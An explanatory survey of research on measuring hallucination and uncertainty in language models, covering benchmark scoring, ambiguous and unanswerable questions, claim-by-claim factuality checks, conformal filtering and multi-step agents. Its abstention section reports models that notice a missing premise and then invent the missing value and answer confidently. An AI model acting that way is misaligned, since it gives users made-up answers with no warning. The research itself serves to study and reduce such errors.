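A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, came third on that measure with 8%. A model that got 5% of the questions right, got 7.6% wrong and declined the rest would also have a hallucination rate of 7.6/95 = 8%, but only 40% of the answers it gave would be right.

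The net score has a similar weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues suggest reducing the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. A model that answered everything with 50% accuracy would then score 25 instead of 0 and rank above one that declined everything. But the change would also encourage more guessing, because answering would raise the expected score whenever a model's confidence was above 33%, rather than 50%.

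### What the score tells a reader about one answer

When Fable 5.2 gives a full answer to a question like those in the benchmark, the answer should be right about 79/(79 + 12) = 87% of the time. Neither the accuracy of 79% nor the hallucination rate of 57% gives that figure directly. The 87% is the same for every answer, so as a confidence score it would have an AUROC of 0.5.

A reader's question may be easier or harder than those in the benchmark. The benchmark uses questions chosen to be difficult for current models and gives the models no tools, so a chatbot with web search will probably do better on everyday questions. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model would answer a question about Indonesian tax law. The score for the relevant field is a better guide than the overall score.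 At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

Unlike the net score, a refusal depends on the question. A reader who gets one knows to look elsewhere, and refusing prevents some wrong answers. When Fable 5.2 did answer, it was wrong about one time in eight, with no similar warning to the reader. Identifying those errors requires a confidence score for each answer or a check against an outside source.

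## Questions that are ambiguous or have no answer

Lin and colleagues' question about when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl had two defensible answers in 2023: 2017 for the season and 2018 for the game. Suppose a model that knows this answers "2017" in five of ten runs and "2018" in the other five. Its semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and if the NLI model finds no similarity between the two years, the degree score gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. A model that knows nothing about the team and guesses evenly between two years gets the same scores. The user can resolve the ambiguity by specifying the season or the game, but rewording the question won't help a model that never learned the date.

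Agreement can also mislead, because a model that always answers "2018" has a semantic entropy of 0, which gives no warning to a user who wanted the season. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one that leaves out a detail the reader would need. In an example from their instructions, a question about the first club to win three named football competitions loses that detail when the names are replaced with "all three of those tournaments". Given questions like this, three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters overwhelmingly picked one interpretation and answered it with apparent confidence.

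### When several answers are right

Some questions have several right answers however carefully the user words them. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give the example of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. They treat the truth as a distribution p\* over the possible answers and compare it with the model's distribution p:

−Σ p\* ln p = H(p\*) + Σ p\* ln(p\* / p).

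The left side is the total uncertainty. H(p\*), the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part. The remaining term is the epistemic part, which is 0 when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

If 2017 and 2018 are equally good answers to a question about the Eagles, a model that gives each a probability of 50% has an entropy of 0.69 nats and an epistemic uncertainty of 0. A model that gives 2018 a probability of 99% has a lower entropy, 0.06, but a higher epistemic uncertainty, 1.61, so entropy ranks the two models in the wrong order.

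Entropy is less likely to mislead when a question has only one right answer. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is then −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, so the epistemic part is large. Low entropy is a weaker guarantee that it is small, because the model may be confidently wrong. The bound that Tomov and colleagues prove for low entropy therefore depends on the model's average accuracy.

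They also prove that p alone is not enough to separate the two parts. Suppose a model asked for one component of the fire triangle splits its probability equally among heat, fuel and oxygen. If all three are equally good answers, its epistemic uncertainty is 0. If only one were right, the same prediction would have an epistemic uncertainty of ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

To test this on real questions, the researchers estimated p\* by counting how often each answer appeared alongside the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. They used an entailment model to check that the passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, they counted heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

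The table shows how often each score correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, except that the ensemble combines three models.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
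| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ensemble did best or nearly best on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA\*. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores ranked epistemic uncertainty backwards, because a model that concentrates its probability on one answer is far from the true distribution.

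However, a reader usually wants a correct answer, whether or not the model gives each answer as often as it appears in Wikipedia. A model that always says "oxygen" when asked for a part of the fire triangle is always right, yet this test gives it a high epistemic uncertainty. Similarly, a drug isn't a better treatment because more articles mention it. The near-chance results show that the scores don't measure distance from p\*, but the scores might still predict mistakes.

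Goloburda and colleagues found that uncertainty scores correlated most strongly with correctness on questions with a single answer, even when any valid answer counted as correct. One reason is that an ideal model gives each of N equally good answers a probability of 1/N, so −ln p rises from 0 for one answer to 1.61 for five, although the model makes no mistakes. Agreement between samples falls for the same reason.

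*MAQA* (2024), the source of the questions in MAQA\*, found that AUROC fell much more on questions with several right answers than on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. The paper suggests that most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer, which the model gives.

### Questions that should not get a direct answer

Other questions have no answer that a model could responsibly give. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets to test whether models abstain on such questions. It counts a response as abstaining if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question. The benchmark covers six situations, shown here with illustrative examples.

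| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | How many intelligent species live in our galaxy? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Outdated information | The Eagles question, put to a model trained before they won again in February 2025 |
| Subjective | Was Bach a better composer than Mozart? |
| Missing context | A shopping problem that leaves out one of the prices |
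| Unclear intent | The Eagles question, without "season" or "game" |

The researchers made some of the questions with missing context by deleting everything before the final question in problems from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU. An LLM judge labelled the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, or how often the model abstained when it should have.

The share of unanswerable questions that the 20 models declined to answer ranged from nearly all in a set about famously unknown facts to almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

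Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, were worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on maths and science questions, the main focus of the reasoning training. Allowing s1.1 to write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

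The reasoning often mentioned the problem, but the final answer didn't take it into account. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers, as right-or-wrong benchmarks do. Results from checkpoints of another model, Tülu 3, fit this explanation. The early stages of its post-training improved abstention in most situations, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced it.

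*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3 models. One problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the rate only for the minutes after the sixteenth. The models typically wrote that the rate for the earlier minutes was missing, then made one up. Even after explicitly identifying a missing premise, Qwen3-4B still answered more than 40% of the time.

Li and Gu tried two remedies. The first was a two-sentence prompt telling the model to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. The second was to train the model for ten steps on the payphone problem alone, moving its token probabilities towards those it produced with the prompt. The training used no reference answers or labels. The table gives the percentage of test questions each version handled correctly.

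| Model | Question | Original | With prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unanswerable | 53.5 | 69.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answerable | 84.7 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable | 47.0 | 74.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answerable | 90.6 | 90.3 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unanswerable | 47.8 | 78.7 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answerable | 92.1 | 90.0 | 89.1 |

When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone problem and trained Qwen3-4B on that version, the overall improvement disappeared. Kirichenko and colleagues had also used a prompt to make models abstain more often, but doubted that it addressed what they saw as a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. The Qwen3 results suggest that the problem is less severe for missing premises, because the models can often identify the gap but don't act on it. This may not be true of outdated facts, where nothing in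 the question reveals the problem.

Newer and larger models still have trouble. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for robots, and GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. When the right answer was included, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8).

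Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention on the version with the correct answer as a mistake. This seems harsh, because a model that doesn't know an obscure finding is right to abstain, and it can't notice when the correct option has been removed. The small average change could therefore reflect ignorance of Arctic science as well as poor judgement about when to answer. Even so, a high abstention rate alone is weak evidence that a model can recognise a faulty question.

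### Two kinds of uncertainty, many definitions

One possible remedy is to report aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, so that a high aleatoric score prompts a request for clarification and a high epistemic score prompts a search for information. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, a position paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue that this division is too unstable to rely on. They show that published definitions of the two terms contradict each other even in very simple cases.

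Suppose a program is learning to predict a coin, and after training only two theories fit its data: the coin always lands heads, or it always lands tails. A common definition measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining theories disagree,

epistemic = H(average prediction) − average H(individual prediction).

The average prediction is 50% heads, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each theory's own prediction is certain and has an entropy of 0. Epistemic uncertainty under this definition is the difference, 1 bit, which is the maximum. Another definition counts how many theories remain plausible. The data have eliminated all but two of the infinitely many possible biases, so by that count epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. Under a third definition, it depends on how similar the case is to the training data, which the example doesn't specify.

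Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data they collect. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains with the best model of the chosen type, so they would include this error. Others would exclude it, because fitting a curve would remove it.

Estimates of the two quantities can also be nearly identical in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on image classifiers in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.8 to 0.999, so reporting both added little information.

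The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even less clear in conversation. Given only the words of the Eagles question, the uncertainty about the year is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But a chatbot can ask whether the user means the season or the game, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user doesn't reply, it becomes irreducible again. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on an older argument from engineering that the choice of label depends only on which uncertainties someone intends to reduce.

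This is a good reason to define the terms before using them, but some versions of the distinction can still be useful. Tomov and colleagues state their definition exactly and restrict it to ambiguity that no clarification can resolve. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms still help developers choose training data.

### Asking a question back

In place of the two labels, Kirchhof and colleagues propose research on three problems that arise in conversation. They call one of them underspecification: the user hasn't supplied enough information, or hasn't made clear what the task is. If t stands for a possible task, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is

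P(y | x) = Σₜ P(y | t) × P(t | x),

with an integral in place of the sum if the possibilities are continuous. The same formula works for different readings of a question. In the Eagles example, the season and game readings each have a probability of 0.5, and an informed model is certain of the year under either one. Learning which the user meant lowers the entropy from 0.69 nats to 0. A model that is guessing would still be guessing afterwards.

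Underspecified questions are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, are ambiguous. Their example is the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out, because the answer depends on the country. Many experiments in the earlier sections used this dataset, so ambiguity may partly explain why scores tended to do worse on it than on TriviaQA.

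Another proposal, interactive learning, would reduce this uncertainty by having the model ask the user questions. Deciding how many to ask is hard. Too many will drive users away, but with too few the model must either cover every possibility at length or make its own assumptions. In a study that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 identified ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and human raters found only 53% of the follow-up questions helpful.

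They also propose that models express any remaining uncertainty in words. "The game was in February 2018, at the end of the 2017 season" is more useful than "2018, 50% confident", because it gives both possible years and explains why they differ. The explanation would have to match the model's actual uncertainty, since a model could also recite alternatives it learned from similar questions.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested part of this programme. At each step, a model working as an online shopper or a household robot in a text simulation gives one number for its confidence in its next action and another for how much of the request is unclear. If the second number is at least 0.5, the model must ask for clarification. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks, for example by deleting a product's colour or changing the instruction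 to "put a mug somewhere". If the model asked about one of these tasks, it received the full instruction.

Averaged over five models, the method's F1 score for asking for clarification at the right times on the household tasks was 73% higher than that of a method that uses a single confidence number. F1 combines precision, the share of requests that were justified, with recall, the share of vague tasks on which the agent asked.

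The absolute results are less impressive. If half the tasks are vague, an agent that always asks has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Matsnev's method averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. F1 gives no credit for staying quiet when a request is clear, so this comparison is somewhat unfair to the method. GPT-5.1 shows how much the setting matters:

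| Tasks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Shopping | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

In the household, GPT-5.1 rarely asked without good reason but failed to ask about roughly half of the vague tasks. In the shop, nearly three quarters of its requests for clarification were about tasks that were already fully specified. The extra instructions also slightly reduced the share of tasks completed across all the benchmarks and models, to 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the method with one number.

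### When total uncertainty is enough

Lin and colleagues measured only total uncertainty, arguing that separating its parts is complex and that practical applications typically don't require it. They add that if the questions are similarly open-ended, ranking them by total uncertainty should also roughly rank them by epistemic uncertainty. A service that answers only questions with one short factual answer nearly meets this condition.

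The condition fails when a service receives both questions with one correct answer and questions with several. Suppose a model is asked for an example of a desert animal and names five suitable animals equally often. The semantic entropy of its answers is 1.61 nats, twice the 0.80 nats in the earlier example, where three in ten answers about Australia's capital were wrong. Any threshold low enough to withhold the answers about Australia would also withhold the answers about animals, which are all correct.

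Total uncertainty can still work on a mixture of question types if the system is meant to withhold both wrong answers and answers to unclear questions. When Goloburda and colleagues combined their three types of question and counted any direct answer to a vague question as a mistake, scores based purely on agreement often did best. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that a single number suits an automated system that only has to apply a threshold.

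Information about ambiguity can still improve the decision to withhold. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the error rate rose with semantic entropy on clear questions but changed much less on ambiguous ones. They trained separate error predictors for the two groups and combined them according to the probability a that a question was ambiguous:

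error score = (1 − a) × E_clear + a × E_ambiguous.

Adding ambiguity information raised some scores by more than 10 points on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 100 is a perfect ranking. It helped even on TriviaQA, where about 16% of questions are ambiguous despite the dataset's reputation for single answers.

Estimating *a* is harder. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy separated ambiguous from clear questions in AmbigQA with an AUROC of only 0.54. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states reached 0.73 on AmbigQA but only 0.56 on TriviaQA. A developer would therefore need labelled examples of ambiguous questions from the service's own users to check whether the estimate is good enough to use.

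## Long answers that mix true and false claims

A clear question can still get an answer that is only partly right. Suppose a model writes a biography containing twenty claims, eighteen true and two false. Marking the whole biography wrong gives it the same grade as one the model made up entirely. A score of 90% is fairer, but the reader can't tell from it which two claims to ignore. If the model abstained, the reader would avoid the two errors but lose the eighteen true claims.

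Researchers evaluate long answers claim by claim because accurate answers can differ in what they include. Ten accurate biographies of the same person can include different details, and semantic entropy computed over whole texts would count those differences as disagreement.

### How FActScore counts supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used this approach on biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages:

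1. A model writes the biography.
2. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, splits the text into claims, and a person corrects the list.
3. Another person checks each claim against Wikipedia and marks it as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request.
4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

The researchers average this share over the biographies that a model agrees to write. They evaluate claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

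| Model | Claims per biography | FActScore (%) | Without irrelevant claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.5 | 49 |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 58.3 | 65 |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 40.8 | 71.5 | 85 |

The last column is calculated from the published share of each label. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, which lowered its score by about 14 points even where the copied statements were true.

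When two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people its training data probably mentioned most often to 16% for the rarest. In all three models, claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. PerplexityAI's unsupported sentences had citations about as often (37.6%) as its supported sentences (36.0%), so a citation did not indicate that a sentence was accurate.

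Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers. These retrieve passages from Wikipedia and ask a language model whether each claim is true. For each of the three models, the best checker's score came within 2 points of the human score. But the checker that worked best for InstructGPT and ChatGPT scored PerplexityAI 9.9 points too low.

A checker can also get the number of supported claims right while misjudging many individual claims. If it wrongly passes 10 claims in 100 and wrongly fails another 10, its count is exactly right, but a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT was better than a smaller LLaMA model at checking individual claims, but most of its mistakes were passing unsupported claims, which inflated its count. The best checker for comparing models may therefore not be the best for warning a reader about a particular claim.

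### What an answer leaves out

A model can get a high FActScore by writing very little. Even a longer text can omit something essential. One biography of Mary I of England, for example, explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it.

LongFact, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers more subjects and gives some credit for completeness. *IUQ* (2026) describes it as 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, including chemistry and historical events. The accompanying checker, SAFE, verifies each claim with Google Search. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the formulas for the score. If S of an answer's claims are supported, P is their share of all its claims, and K is the number of supported claims an answer should contain, then

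R_K = min(S/K, 1) and F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K).

With K = 36, the biography with eighteen true claims and two false ones has a precision P of 0.9 and a recall R_K of 0.5, so it scores 0.64. An answer with two claims, both true, scores 0.11.

This kind of recall counts claims regardless of their importance. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) also object that LongFact bases K on the number of claims a group of models typically writes. They instead retrieve documents about each question, extract the most important facts, and count how many the answer covers. The table shows results for three of their six models, in per cent.

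| Model | Biographies: precision | Biographies: recall | LongFact: precision | LongFact: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 | 9.9 | 34.4 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 | 9.1 | 38.6 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 | 10.9 | 28.6 | 44.4 |

On LongFact, Gemini wrote about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38. Gemini's recall was 1.8 points higher, but its precision was 10 points lower. Three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact, although Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are better at precision than recall.

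Their framework can also give more weight to important facts, which they find models cover better than the full set of facts. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) also weight claims by importance in *MAD-Fact*. They built LongHalluQA, a Chinese test of long answers, and found that larger models were generally more consistent with the facts and that Chinese models did best on Chinese content.

### Errors in the checking

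The biographies in the table have a precision of about 14%, whereas ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023 on the same set of people. The newer models are unlikely to be four times worse. Most claims that failed the newer test were missing from the retrieved documents, and far fewer contradicted them, so the difference probably depends heavily on how much text the checker retrieves.

"Not supported" had several meanings in the 2023 study too. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13. Seven were about things Wikipedia should have mentioned if they were true, such as a film role. Five were subjective, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong.

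The way a program splits the text into claims can also change the score. "Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" contains two claims, or three if "Curie won a Nobel Prize" counts separately. If a program split each of the two false claims in the twenty-claim biography into three overlapping ones, the score would drop from 90% to 75%, even though the text was the same.

To show which stage failed, a benchmark needs human labels for both. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FastFact-Bench, which has these labels for 400 long answers from five earlier benchmarks, including LongFact and the FActScore biographies. The answers average 465 words.

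### SelfCheckGPT: comparing a text with its alternatives

Claims can be checked against a source only if the source covers them. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) instead compares each sentence with other texts that the same model wrote for the same prompt. In the most accurate version, the model writes one main text at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1. A language model then judges whether each of the 20 supports a given sentence in the main text. The sentence's score is the share of the 20 that don't support it, so a sentence supported by five scores 0.75.

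The researchers tested this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, with human labels for 1,908 sentences. Since 73% of the sentences contained an error, random guessing would score 73.0 on their main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and human ratings.

| Method | Finding wrong sentences | Correlation for whole passages |
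|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 83.2 | 0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an NLI model | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an LLM | 93.4 | 0.78 |
| LLM check against a Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 0.86 |

An average passage had eight sentences, so checking each sentence against 20 samples takes the LLM version 160 judgements per passage. Using only four samples lowered the correlation just from 0.78 to 0.76. The NLI version takes even less compute and is nearly as accurate.

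Errors were harder to detect in passages that mixed true and false claims. When Manakul and colleagues excluded entirely false passages and looked only for major errors in the rest, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, against 29.7 for guessing. Checking against the Wikipedia paragraph scored 65.3. Outside information helped most on passages that weren't entirely false, where readers most need to know which sentences to doubt. Like other agreement checks, SelfCheckGPT also misses errors that the model repeats across its answers.

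### Biographies of people who don't exist

Shorinwa and colleagues' question to GPT-4o mini about Jamie Feldman's best cookbook assumed that the author existed. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026) built a test from such trap questions in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*. They wrote 77 prompts asking for biographies of people with fake names. Some names combine parts of real ones ("Donald Robinette Biden Jr."), others change a few letters ("Albert Einstan"), and a few belong to fictional characters. Four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters answered each prompt five times.

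A useful uncertainty score should be low when a model refuses or corrects the mistake, and high when it makes up a life. Token probabilities can fail here because a model may invent a biography in very predictable words. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort the answers first. An NLI model identifies refusals, and a search of the database Wikidata separates corrected answers from invented ones. If p̄ is the length-normalised probability of a claim, or of the whole text for a refusal, their score, called RU, is

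- 1 − p̄ for a refusal or a corrected answer
- p̄ for an invented answer.

An invented claim with p̄ = 0.9 thus gets an uncertainty of 0.9 instead of 0.1. The table gives AUROCs for the claim-level version of RU and for the best existing score on each model. The last two columns include 50 extra questions about real people.

| Model | Traps: best existing | Traps: RU | Mixed: best existing | Mixed: RU |
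|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

RU did best in six of the eight comparisons, but this was probably due in large part to the sorting step. A failed search for the person already makes the answer suspect, and the existing scores used no such search, so the sorting label alone would have been a fairer baseline. The correctness labels came from another language model, Yi-Lightning, which also helped to build the questions and split the answers into claims.

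The existing scores provide cleaner evidence for working with individual claims. On the trap questions, the best score that combined claim-level uncertainties outperformed the best whole-text entropy score by 0.03 to 0.22 on all four models.

### Removing claims with a statistical guarantee

A developer who has a confidence score for each claim still has to decide which claims to delete. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns any score into a guarantee about error rates. To get a 90% guarantee from 99 checked answers, a developer would do the following:

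1. Collect 99 questions like those the system will receive, generate an answer to each, and split the answers into claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, and have people check whether it is right.
3. For each answer, record the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are right.
4. Sort the 99 cut-offs and take the 90th smallest.
5. Delete every claim in a new answer that falls below this cut-off, and have a model join the rest into readable text.

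Suppose the two false claims in the biography have confidences of 0.55 and 0.82. The cut-off for step 3 is then just above 0.82. If nine of the true claims score below that, the filter removes them too, and nine claims remain.

To see why the method works, suppose someone also checked the new answer and found its cut-off. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, that cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold from step 4, so the filter removes every wrong claim. The probability that all the remaining claims are right is therefore at least 90%.

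With n checked answers and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest cut-off, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If no two cut-offs are equal, the probability of an error-free result is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or between 90% and 91% in the example. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine checked answers.

The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, or even informative. Random scores would give the same guarantee, but the filter would delete far more true claims. Confident errors also make the filter delete more true claims. If 11 of the 99 answers have a false claim with very high confidence, their cut-offs are the 11 highest. The 90th smallest cut-off is then one of them, so the filter will delete nearly everything from most new answers.

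### How much text survived

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets, and personally checked the claims. The score that worked best was how often a claim reappeared in five other answers. Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of errors, and raising that share to 80% meant removing about half the claims. On Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by around 15 points. Removing a tenth had a similar effect on maths problems.

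A filtered answer can be correct but incomplete. In one maths problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1, and got i⁻²⁵ wrong. The filter deleted that step, so the reader had to work out that term.

Later experiments with smaller models removed much more. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) also aimed for 80% but used scores calculated from token probabilities. The standard method deleted about 81% of the true claims by Gemma 3 12B and 82% of those by Mistral 7B, leaving both models' answers with fewer than five claims on average.

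The filter may remove every claim from some answers, and the usual measure counts these empty answers as successes. Suppose the filter empties 60 answers in 100 and 30 of the other 40 are free of errors. The measured success rate is 90%, but a reader who receives any text has only a 75% chance that it is all correct. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the share of non-empty answers and the accuracy among them. It also tests whether the remaining text contains enough information to answer the question. In its experiments, which gave the models reference documents, strict targets often produced answers with little or no useful content.

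### An average guarantee can fail on a topic

The 90% is an average over both questions and possible sets of checked answers. If a developer keeps using one threshold set from 99 checked answers, its true rate may be somewhat above or below 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the checked ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that it failed when the questions changed or when they added distractors.

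Even with the right mix of questions, results can be much worse on some topics than on others. The table shows percentages for Gemma 3 12B with a target of 80%. "Error-free" is the share of filtered answers with no wrong claims.

| Topic | Standard: error-free | Adaptive: error-free | Standard: claims removed | Adaptive: claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65 | 81 | 81 | 89 |
| Events | 74 | 78 | 79 | 81 |
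| Inventions | 86 | 80 | 88 | 83 |
| Movies | 88 | 80 | 85 | 81 |

Rubashevskii and colleagues propose an adaptive version as a remedy. A small neural network uses the wording of each question to predict how strict the filter needs to be, and the method rescales the claim scores accordingly. The average guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor. The method brought all eight topics to within about 2 points of the target, mainly by deleting more claims on difficult topics and fewer on easy ones.

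Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found a similar problem in biographies, where the standard method's reliability varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their method can guarantee the target separately for groups that the developer defines in advance, such as medical topics. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also offers guarantees for separate groups, but notes that this doesn't determine how many claims remain after filtering.

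To keep more text, Cherian and colleagues trained a combination of four confidence scores. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. They also let the target vary, so that the system keeps about 70% of the claims and, when necessary, reports a lower probability that they are all true. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee left almost nothing of GPT-3.5's answer. Lowering the guarantee to 63% kept nearly all of the answer but allowed up to a 37% chance that it contained at least one false claim.

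## Tasks of many steps: why reliable steps do not make a reliable result

In a task of many steps, later steps build on earlier ones. An LLM that rebooks a flight may have to find the customer's record, read the fare rules, search for seats and change the booking. If it misreads the fare rules, it can carry out every later step perfectly and still make the wrong booking. By contrast, a reader can check the claims in a biography one at a time, because a wrong birthplace doesn't make the list of publications wrong.

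Researchers call an LLM that works this way an agent. At each step it chooses an action, such as a search or a database command, and reads the result. It adds both to a record, which it uses to choose the next action. The whole sequence is called a run. The user often sees only the final message, which may look the same whether or not an earlier step went wrong.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), Oh, Park and colleagues argued that research on confidence scores should move from single answers to whole runs. They tested existing scores on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer service for a shop or phone company and a second LLM plays the customer. They averaged each score over everything the agent wrote in a run, then checked whether the average predicted success. The last two columns give AUROCs.

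| Agent and setting | Successful runs (%) | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shop | 50.9 | 0.597 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, phone company | 51.7 | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, shop | 44.7 | 0.469 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, phone company | 96.5 | 0.645 | 0.580 |

Most of these figures are close to what guessing would give, and those in the last row depend on very few failures. Oh and colleagues didn't test agreement between samples, which they think would take too much computation for long runs. Ten samples at each of 50 steps would mean 500 generations, and if an agent repeated a step that sends an email, it would send the email again.

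Averaging also ignores what an agent learns along the way. A vague request should make the agent uncertain at first, and a good question or a database lookup should then reduce that uncertainty. But in the phone company runs, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so a fall in uncertainty did not show that the agent had found the right information.

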